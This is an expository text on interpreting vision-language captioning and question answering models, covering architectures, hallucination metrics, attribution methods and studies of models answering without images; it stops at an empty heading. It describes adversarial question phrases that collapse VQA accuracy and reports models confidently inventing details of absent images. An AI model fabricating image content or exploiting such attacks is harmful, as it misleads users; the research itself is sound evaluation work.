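# Interpreting Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Models

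## How captioning and question answering models work, and what it means to interpret them

Image captioning is the task of describing a picture in words, and visual question answering is the task of answering a question about one. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the form of question answering still used today, in which a system takes an image and a free-form question in ordinary language and returns an answer in ordinary language, most often a single word. For a photograph of a car waiting at a red traffic light, a good caption would be "A car waits at a red traffic light", and a good answer to "What colour is the light?" would be "red". Researchers used to build separate systems for the two tasks. Today a single vision-language model, which takes an image and text and produces text, usually does both, and a caption is its response to a request for a description.

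A caption or an answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model that had only learned that "red" is a frequent answer to questions about lights would give that answer even without a photograph. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad definition, under which interpreting a model means extracting the knowledge and mechanisms it has learned, in order to explain how and why it produces its outputs. Here, the model being explained is the captioning or question answering model itself. Researchers also use captions and answers to explain other networks, such as image classifiers, but that is a separate practice.

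### From one image vector to a row of visual tokens

In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) joined an image network to a recurrent text generator and trained the pair to maximise the likelihood of the human-written caption given the image. The image network in this early design was convolutional, meaning it passed small filters across the picture, and it condensed the whole photograph into one fixed-length vector (see the 2019 survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods*). The generator then wrote the caption word by word, updating an internal state at each step.

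Question answering models had a similar structure. The best one that Agrawal and colleagues tested took 4,096 numbers from the last hidden layer of an image classifier and encoded the question with a recurrent network. It converted the image and the question to 1,024 numbers each, multiplied the two sets element by element, and used a classifier to choose among the 1,000 most frequent answers. Those made up 82.67% of the answers in the training and validation data, and the model could not give any others.

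The single vector makes interpretation awkward because the lamp, car and road all share the same 4,096 numbers, and no position in the model represents the lamp alone. Later captioning models kept a grid of image features and reweighted its cells for each word. *Visual Question Answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) traces the further move to encoders that cut the image into patches and to pretrained language models that handle the text.

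*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which is small by current standards, but interpretability studies often use it and its parts are easy to list. The model divides a photograph of 336 × 336 pixels into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. That makes 576 patches, the figure given in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), and the lamp might fill two or three of them.

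An image encoder turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that this encoder has 24 layers. These layers mix information between patches. In a photo of a street, the vector at a lamp's position therefore also contains information about the rest of the street, and some information about the lamp may be in vectors at distant positions. This matters whenever a study treats one vector as one piece of the picture.

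The connector, here a two-layer network, then maps each vector into the language model's input space. Its outputs are the visual tokens. Alibaba's newer Qwen3-VL models also have an encoder, a connector and a language model. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), their connector merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token, and additional visual features enter the language model at its first three layers.

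A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each. The visual tokens take their place in front of the tokens of the question, so that the input becomes one long sequence, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write as

$$(p_1, \dots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \dots, e_{T_t}),$$

with $p$ for visual tokens and $e$ for text. From here on the language model applies the same operations to both.

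### Inside the language model

The language model in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 32 transformer layers. After each layer the model holds a vector, the hidden state, at every position in the sequence. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}.$$

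Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of attention and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. The formula omits normalisation and bias terms. Each layer adds its outputs to the previous hidden state, so it makes sense to ask at which layer "red" can first be read from the hidden state, or what happens when a researcher removes one of those outputs from the sum.

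Attention is the operation by which one position reads from others. A layer contains several attention heads in parallel, and each head computes three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The query of the reading position, multiplied by the key of another position, gives a score for how much to read from there. For head $j$ the weights are

$$A^{\ell,j} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{\ell,j}(K^{\ell,j})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d/H}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ik} = \begin{cases} 0 & k \le i \\ -\infty & k > i \end{cases}$$

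where $d$ is the length of a hidden state, $H$ the number of heads, and row $i$ holds the weights with which position $i$ reads from each position $k$. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values and passes it through an output matrix, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads to get $a_i^{\ell}$.

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The term $M$ is the causal mask. If the third score belongs to a position later in the sequence than the one doing the reading, the mask sets that score to minus infinity. Its weight becomes exactly zero, and the other two weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Each position can therefore read only from itself and earlier positions.

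After the last layer $L$ the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position $N$ by an output matrix $E$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$P_N = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_N^{L}).$$

The result is a probability for every possible next token. In the simplest procedure, the model picks the most likely token, say "red", adds it to the sequence, and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the text. Each new word in a caption can therefore depend on the earlier words as well as on the photograph. For example, after "a red traffic", the model can predict "light" with very little information from the photograph.

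Training does not separate these two sources. In the set-up that Krojer and colleagues describe, the loss for a caption $y$ of an image $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

which falls whenever the correct next word becomes more probable, whether the image or the preceding text made it so. Training the connector alone on this loss, with encoder and language model frozen, is enough to get a working captioner. Liu and colleagues went further: after a first stage on 558,000 image–text pairs they also tuned the language model, on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers.

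Because the visual tokens come before the question and the mask is causal, they cannot attend to the question, though they can attend to any text placed before the image. At every layer, the hidden states at the lamp's patches are the same whether the question concerns the colour of the light or the number of cars. The model can therefore select the lamp only at later positions, when the question tokens or the final position attend to the patches. Zhang and colleagues point out that attention is the only operation that carries information between positions. Within the language model, every route from the visual tokens to the answer runs through attention weights, which a researcher can set to zero.

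### Scoring answers and captions

Most of the findings in this field are changes in a score, so the scores need exact definitions. VQA accuracy starts from the fact that people disagree. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten human answers to each question and gave partial credit:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{number of annotators who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right),$$

averaged over the ten possible sets of nine annotators. Suppose eight annotators call the light "red" and two call it "orange". The answer "red" scores 1. The answer "orange" finds two matches in eight of the sets and one match in the other two, so it scores (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6. Apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers, the match has to be exact.

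The formula favors common answers. A system that says "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions, according to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016), although "yes" is the majority answer to only 58% of them. People who could see the image scored only 83.30% across all questions, because they word their answers differently and sometimes disagree.

Captions are harder to score because many different sentences fit one picture. The usual metrics measure similarity to human-written captions, and they can favor captions that mention things not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show an example in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, where one model's caption for a photograph of a woman on a phone added a bench that was not there. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard similarity metric, while another caption without the bench scored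 0.54. Such an addition is called a hallucination, which is a statement in the output about image content that the image does not support.

Their remedy was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

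Suppose a model captions the street photograph "A car waits at a red traffic light next to a bus", but the photograph contains no bus. It correctly captions another photograph "A dog lies on a bed". The two captions mention five objects, one of which is absent, so CHAIR$_i$ is 1/5 = 0.20. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIR$_s$ is 1/2 = 0.50. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

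CHAIR covers only the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object labels and human captions. A list of synonyms maps words such as "player" to categories such as "person". An object counts as present if either the labels or the human captions include it; Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one source inflated the hallucination rate. CHAIR doesn't check the colours of objects, so "A car waits at a green traffic light" gets a perfect zero even if the light in the photograph is red.

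CHAIR is also sensitive to the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". Average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIR$_i$ from 10.5% to 18.8%, and CHAIR$_s$ from 32.7% to 62.7%. CHAIR figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same prompt and length limit. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, asks for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

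Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. It replaces the caption with yes/no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?". The standard version uses 500 COCO images and asks six questions about each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling might pick a toothbrush for the street scene. Popular sampling picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. Adversarial sampling, usually the hardest, picks those that most often appear with the objects in the picture, perhaps a bus.

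The main POPE score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that says "yes" to everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives it an F1 of 66.7% even though it is no more accurate than a coin flip. The original LLaVA scored 68.65% on the random version and said "yes" 95% of the time. Every F1 score should therefore be reported with the share of "yes" answers.

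Li and colleagues checked whether two models' answers to such questions were consistent with their captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects that its answers had marked as absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned 5 of 1,445. That is good agreement, at least for models that do not answer "yes" to nearly every question.

POPE is still used, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), but it is dated. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous; 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong. With corrected labels, the top-ranked of seventeen models fell to tenth. *DASH* (2025) also treats the label noise among the few remaining false alarms as a sign that the benchmark is saturated. A one-point gain on POPE, which many papers on repairing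 these models would count as an improvement, can be smaller than the error in the labels.

### What counts as evidence about a model

Researchers gather evidence about how a model reaches its output by changing its inputs, reading its hidden states, or intervening inside it. Each kind of evidence supports different conclusions, and many disputes in the field come from treating one kind as if it were another.

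Behavioural tests change the input and record the output. If a researcher recolours the lamp green and the answer changes to "green", the researcher can conclude that the answer depends on the lamp without examining the model's internals. Researchers call this dependence on the relevant content of the image grounding. If the answer stays "red", the test does not explain why. The new colour may never have reached the hidden states, or it may have reached them but been overridden by the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the words and its general knowledge alone.

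Accuracy on unchanged inputs is even weaker evidence. Agrawal and colleagues' best early model scored 57.75% with the image, and a version that received only the question scored 50.39%, so most of that score could be achieved without the image. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that receive the image at several layers.

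Readings are methods for finding information in the hidden states while the model runs as usual. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier, to tell red lamps from green ones using only the vectors at the lamp's patches. Another common tool, the logit lens, passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output layer to see which words get the highest scores. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information in a form the tool can extract, but later layers may not use it.

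Failure to find an interpretation is also inconclusive, because the tool may be at fault. Krojer and colleagues compared three ways of translating visual tokens into words, using the same hidden states each time. The share of tokens that came out as meaningful was more than twice as high with their own method as with either older one.

Interventions change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. Attention knockout blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen others. If the probability of "red" drops sharply when the question tokens can no longer attend to the lamp's patches, that connection mattered. Activation patching replaces hidden states from one run with those from another. If patching states from a green-light run into a red-light run changes the answer to "green", those states carry the colour in a form that the rest of the model uses. Lin and colleagues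 likewise distinguish passive diagnostic tools from causal methods that perturb the model.

Interventions come closest to showing how a model works, but they have weaknesses. Blocking or patching puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training, so its output may get worse because of the disturbance itself and not because the particular information was lost. Controls, such as blocking an equal number of irrelevant patches, reduce this worry but do not fully remove it. A null result is also hard to interpret, because if two routes carry the colour information, cutting only one may change nothing. A large effect shows that a place in the model matters for the examples tested, but it does not show what the model computes there.

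An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model computed. It can be one without the other. A heat map, for example, scores image regions by their supposed importance for an output. If it highlights the traffic light but the model answered "red" from its language prior, the map is plausible but unfaithful. A map centred on the brake lights of the waiting car would look like a mistake to most people, but it would be faithful if the model had relied on them.

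Attention weights can cause this confusion because they are part of the real computation and also make attractive pictures. Lin and colleagues, summarising a debate about text models, say that attention should not be equated directly with explanation, though it helps researchers diagnose errors and form hypotheses. A high weight on the lamp shows that a head read from that position, but not what information it took or whether later layers used it. To test whether the explanation is faithful, a researcher has to alter what it refers to, by recolouring the lamp or blocking its patches, and see whether the answer changes.

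## Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Since 2016, researchers have changed or removed the image to test whether a model's answer depends on it, first with small models that chose from a fixed list of answers and recently with the largest commercial systems. They have repeatedly shown that models can answer many questions from the wording alone. How much of a model's accuracy this explains is harder to determine, because the estimate depends on how the researcher removes the image and on what blind guessing would score.

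### Frequent answers in the early data

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested one model that used a single vector for the whole image and two that used attention over image regions. They used the 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", that people had asked about at least 25 different images. For 56% of these questions, the model without attention gave the same answer for at least half of the images. The two models with attention did so for 42% and 40% of the questions.

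Repeating an answer is a mistake only if the correct answer changes from image to image, and often it didn't. People wrote the questions while looking at the images, so they asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half of the images, accuracy ranged from 56% to 73% across models, higher than each model's average over the whole dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore call this behaviour correct in a sense, because the training objective rewards a model for capturing the statistics of its data.

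They also cut the questions short. Given only the first half of the words, the model without attention gave its final answer for 40% of the questions and kept 68% of its accuracy. In a third test, they measured the distance between the correct answer to each test question and the correct answers to the most similar training questions. Accuracy fell as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.62 for two of the models and −0.47 for the third. One model failed on a photograph of green safety cones; the cones in similar training examples were all orange.

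In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) changed the VQA dataset to make it harder for models to score well without using the image. In the original dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. For each question, Goyal and colleagues showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked the worker to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. In the resulting dataset, VQA v2, most questions are paired with two similar images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image gets at least one of the two wrong.

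The strongest of the three models tested, trained on the old data, scored 60.36% on old validation questions and 54.22% on balanced ones. Most of the loss was on yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. A second model answered correctly for both images in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer for both in 59.9%. Training that model on the balanced data improved these figures to 17.7% and 49.4%. Some identical answers may have come from poor vision rather than a language prior, since the two photographs were similar by design.

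Some priors also remained after the balancing. For 22% of the questions, workers could not find a suitable second image. One was "What color is the banana?", because every banana in the similar photographs was yellow. The method works worst on priors that are almost always true, which are the ones a model is most likely to rely on.

VQA v2's training and test questions still have similar answer frequencies, which is another limitation because a model that learns those frequencies benefits from them in the test. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by dividing the questions differently. They grouped questions that shared both their opening words and their answer, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in test. For example, questions that began "What color is the" and had the answer "white" formed one group, whether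 they were about dogs or plates. In one version, the most frequent answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. They called the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". The accuracies below are for VQA v2 and its re-divided version.

| System | Ordinary split | Changed priors |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent training answer for each question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only, no image | 43.01% | 15.95% |
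| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 59.71% | 36.33% |

Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model at the time, fell to 38.35% accuracy on yes/no questions. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a failure to use the image doesn't fully explain the result. The model was also applying a bias toward certain answers, learned in training, to questions where it no longer held.

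VQA-CP is a harsh test because it penalises a model for favouring common answers, which would help on most ordinary photographs. Anyone who knows that the test reverses the training frequencies can also raise a model's score by making it avoid answers that were common in training, even if it uses the image no more than before.

### Changing the words of the question

A model can also neglect the question. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied this with integrated gradients, a method that gives each question word a share of the credit for an answer. Let $F$ be the probability of the answer, $x$ the vectors of the question words and $x'$ an empty question about the same image. The credit for component $i$ is

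$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The method moves in small steps from the empty question to the real one and adds up how much each component changes the answer's probability. If the probability is 0.1 with the empty question and 0.7 with the real one, the components' contributions add up to 0.6.

A visual question answering model correctly answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Attribution assigned most of the credit for this answer to a few words such as "how", and little to "symmetrical". The model still answered "very" when "symmetrical" was changed to "spherical".

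They then used the credits to design attacks. Replacing the subject of a question with an unrelated noun, such as "copyrights", left the answer unchanged for 75.6% of the questions that the model had originally got right. Adding "in not many words", a harmless opening phrase built from high-credit words, to each question lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%. Across three such phrases together, accuracy dropped to 19%. Three control phrases built from low-credit words, such as "tell me", lowered it only to 46.9%. Any added phrase makes a question slightly unusual, but the high-credit phrases lowered accuracy far more than the controls did, so the credits had picked out words on which the answers depended.

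Mudrakarta and colleagues also deleted every word except "color" from all questions, and the model kept more than half of its accuracy. With empty questions it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy, which is an accuracy of about 27.1%. This doesn't support their conclusion that the model relied largely on the image. Goyal and colleagues report 27.38% on the same kind of validation questions for a system that always answers "yes", so the model may not have used the image at all when the questions were empty.

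### Answering with no image at all

All of these models were small and had learned their priors from one dataset. Current models also have the knowledge of a large language model, so they can draw on much more when the image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by asking the usual questions without the image. They call a response a mirage if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt, and reserve "hallucination" for false details about an image that was provided.

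To measure how often this happens, they wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, including "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to the models as plain text. GPT-5 then judged each response, counting it as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

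The descriptions were specific. Gemini-3-Pro reported a Texas plate reading "BYR 3342". When asked to identify the tissue on a nonexistent slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, and it reported diseases more often than normal findings. In that experiment, the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which could also happen in practice when an upload fails.

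They then turned to benchmarks. Four models answered the questions of six well-known benchmarks with and without the images, and Asadi and colleagues compared the two accuracies:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}} \times 100\%.$$

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The prompts still told the model to answer from the image and, for multiple-choice questions, to select exactly one option. These runs therefore measure how well a model answers when told to answer, and are weak evidence of whether it would notice the missing image in a normal conversation.

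ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions earlier.

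This result is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions and answer options contain enough clues to identify most correct answers. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, because they had not been trained on 100,000 questions in the same style. A model that uses X-rays well could still score lower than one that has learned how the question writers choose their wrong options.

Asadi and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 questions without their images, using either the usual prompt or one that added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects of the MMMU-Pro benchmark, accuracy was higher with the usual prompt in 23, higher with the second prompt in 5, and tied in 2.

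They infer that the model works in two different ways, and that when it behaves as if an image were present, it picks up patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That is possible, but the experiment covers one model and changes several things at once. The added instruction also asks the model to give its reason, and it may simply make the model more cautious. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. Whether or not the inference is right, this method will miss some of those questions.

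### Allowing for chance

The mirage score is flawed because it doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with the image. If it guessed at random without the image, it would still get 25% right, for a mirage score of 25/80, or 31%. On yes/no questions, the score would be 50/80, or 63%. In this study, one of the three medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, which alone would raise its score.

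A fairer measure subtracts the chance rate $c$ from both accuracies:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the image} - c}{\text{accuracy with the image} - c}.$$

If the model that scores 80% with images scores 56% without them, its mirage score is 56/80, or 70%, but the corrected figure is (56 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 56%.

Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to apply the correction to some of their results. MicroVQA is a microscopy benchmark of 1,042 questions with options from A to E, so chance accuracy is about 20%.

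| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The first two models still answer many questions from the text alone. Gemini-3-Pro, by contrast, has the best accuracy with the images and the worst without them. Its row also conflicts with a central claim of the study, that in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the further gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts for a second benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM, show the same pattern, with 37.9% without images and a gain of 39.9 points. Different settings in the two sets of runs might explain the conflict.

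Chance affects the proposed remedy too. Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, whose questions have four options. Three models guessing independently at random would remove $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%. Many of the removed questions may therefore be valid tests of vision that a model guessed correctly.

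Even a corrected score measures only what a model can do without the image, not what it does when it has one. A doctor might guess most diagnoses from the case history and still look carefully at every scan. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images.

### Looking for mirages when the image is present

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also ignore images they do receive. A single answer doesn't reveal this, so they ran each question with and without its image and used the comparison as a proxy. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the model complained about the missing image in the run without it, they labelled the response with the image as not mirage-like. They set aside most of the remaining cases as ambiguous.

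The "mirage-like" label is rough. A model that correctly uses an X-ray to answer "no fracture" still gets this label if it would have given the same answer without the image.

They then trained probes to predict the label from the hidden states of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To stop the probes from relying on the topic, they had another model rephrase each question four times and kept pairs of wordings where, with the same image, only one led to a mirage-like response. Linear probes trained on such pairs from three benchmarks were right 72.2% of the time for Ovis and 61.2% for Qwen, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses was right 64.9% and 52.2% of the time. So the hidden states seem to contain information that this word-based classifier misses, though the probes did only seven to nine points better.

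Probes trained on the difference between the hidden states with and without the image did much better, reaching up to 97.4% on VQA-RAD. This result is less impressive than it looks because the labels come from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, and the probes receive the difference between the same two runs. A probe could do well by detecting that the responses differ, which is close to the definition of the label.

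Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence is that the linear probes mostly work best on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help. They reason that a model that answers confidently without help from the text must have got its answer from somewhere else. They measured this help as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer when the question replaces the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the average change was +1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD.

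That remains a guess. Ben-Levi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini classify questions by whether they need an image. It classified 98% of the mirage-like cases in VQA-RAD as needing one, but also 99% of the other cases, so the result reflects the dataset more than mirages. Training separate probes for the two kinds of question did not make the probes more accurate, although one would expect it to if the kinds were distinct. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction a hypothesis, and testing it would require interventions such as activation patching.

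### Blank and mismatched images in newer models

Researchers can also replace the image with an unhelpful one instead of leaving it out. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) paired each question with its own image, another from the same field, one from a different field, and a black rectangle. They tested 14 models, from older open ones to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3, on 19,004 question-image pairs.

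Under an ordinary prompt, the models wrongly answered in 57.3% to 75.0% of all cases. Only three of the four conditions are invalid, so the highest possible rate is 75%, and the models accepted between 76% and 100% of the invalid images. When explicitly prompted to check whether the image matched the question, the more capable models did considerably better. At least some of them can therefore recognise a mismatch, but answer anyway unless told to check.

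Ahmed, Miah and colleagues trace this to the training loss in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026). Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

where the right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, the rest are green, and the photograph always settles the matter. The image is then worth 0.20 on the usual logarithmic scale. For a traffic light that is red half of the time and green the other half, it is worth 0.69. Training pushes a model to look at the light more than three times as hard as it pushes it to look at the banana.

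The loss also never measures how a model responds to a missing image, such as a black rectangle, because ordinary training data contain none. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills in the image that would most likely accompany such a question.

In their own tests on ten kinds of images, seeing the image raised the accuracy of five commercial models by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain. A single average for "dependence on the image" hides most of this variation. They also trained open models to decline when an image was blank or mismatched. Before this training, 45.0% to 88.2% of such images led to a mirage, compared with 2.9% to 18.1% afterward. But the training also made the models refuse some valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs of the same model.

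### Dividing the credit between question and image

Removing the image shows how much accuracy drops without it, but most answers need both inputs, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, offer a rule. Treat the $n$ inputs as players, and let $v(S)$ be the result when only the inputs in the set $S$ are available. The credit of input $j$ is

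$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In words, add the inputs one at a time, note how much the result improves when $j$ arrives, and average over all possible orders.

With just a question and an image there are two orders. Take an invented model with an accuracy of 0.20 given neither input, 0.60 given the question, 0.25 given the image and 0.80 given both. If the question comes first it adds 0.40, and if it comes second it adds 0.55. The image adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second. The credits are

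$$\phi_{\text{question}} = \frac{0.40 + 0.55}{2} = 0.475, \qquad \phi_{\text{image}} = \frac{0.05 + 0.20}{2} = 0.125.$$

They add up to 0.60, which is the whole improvement from 0.20 to 0.80. The question gets 79% of the credit and the image 21%.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, apply the rule to single tokens and image patches, and they use the model's output probability instead of its accuracy. Their reason is that accuracy misses some uses of the image. A model that looks at the traffic light and misreads it as green is wrong with the image and probably wrong without it. Its accuracy doesn't change, although the image determined the answer. Their score for the text adds up the sizes of the credits and ignores their signs:

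$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|}.$$

MM-SHAP ignores the signs of the credits when it calculates the image's share, which can change the result a lot. Suppose the two words of a question have credits of 0.30 and 0.10, and two image patches have credits of 0.10 and −0.08. With the signs, the image contributes 0.02 out of 0.42, or 5%. Without them, it contributes 0.18 out of 0.58, or 31%. MM-SHAP therefore measures how strongly an input affects the answer, whether or not it helps.

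Exact calculation is impractical because 40 tokens have about a trillion subsets. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample $2p + 1$ subsets for $p$ tokens, or 81 here. They expect the sampling errors to average out over a dataset. But after taking absolute values, errors in opposite directions no longer cancel, which probably pulls the scores towards an even split.

On VQA, the text's share was 51.5% in LXMERT and 66.7% in ALBEF, two models that predate the current design. Earlier studies had disagreed about LXMERT. One swapped in random images or questions and found that the model relied more on text, while another deleted parts of the input and found that it relied more on the image. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank extended the method to four text-generating models with 7 billion parameters each. They calculated the credits for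 every generated token and averaged them. On 100 VQA questions, the text's share was 85% to 97%. They also compared the credits for an answer with those for the model's explanation of it, a measure called CC-SHAP.

The text shares of 85% or more do not mean that these models get that much of their answers from language priors, because the question also tells a model what to look for. If a model had perfect vision and no priors, and was always right given both inputs and always wrong otherwise, half of the credit would still go to the question. In a text-generating model, the text also includes instructions on how to answer, and masking those can ruin the output however well the model sees. When Parcalabescu and Frank deleted the question for LXMERT, accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 31% when they deleted the image. They remarked that such a result reflects the task more than the model, and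 the same caution applies to the high text shares here.

All these numbers also depend on how researchers remove an input. Parcalabescu and Frank replace words with a mask token and set the pixels of a patch to zero, which leaves black squares. Others leave the image out, use an average image or substitute another photograph. Each choice gives the model a different input. In the invented example, suppose the researcher replaces the image with an unrelated photograph, which misleads the model and lowers its accuracy when only the question is kept from 0.60 to 0.45. If the other three numbers stay the same, the image's credit rises from 0.125 to 0.20 and its share from 21% to 33%.

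Now suppose someone trains the model to decline whenever it has no image. Its accuracy without the image is then zero, with or without the question. Its accuracy with the image is still 0.25 without the question and 0.80 with it. The question is now credited with 0.275 and the image with 0.525, so the image's share rises to 66%, even though the model handles real photographs as it did before.

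## How heat maps of image regions are computed

Heat maps are meant to show which parts of an image mattered for an answer such as "red" or for a single word of a caption. The image's overall share of the credit for an answer does not show this. Researchers compute a heat map's scores from attention weights, from gradients, or by masking regions and running the model again. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different maps for the same answer.

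### Attention weights

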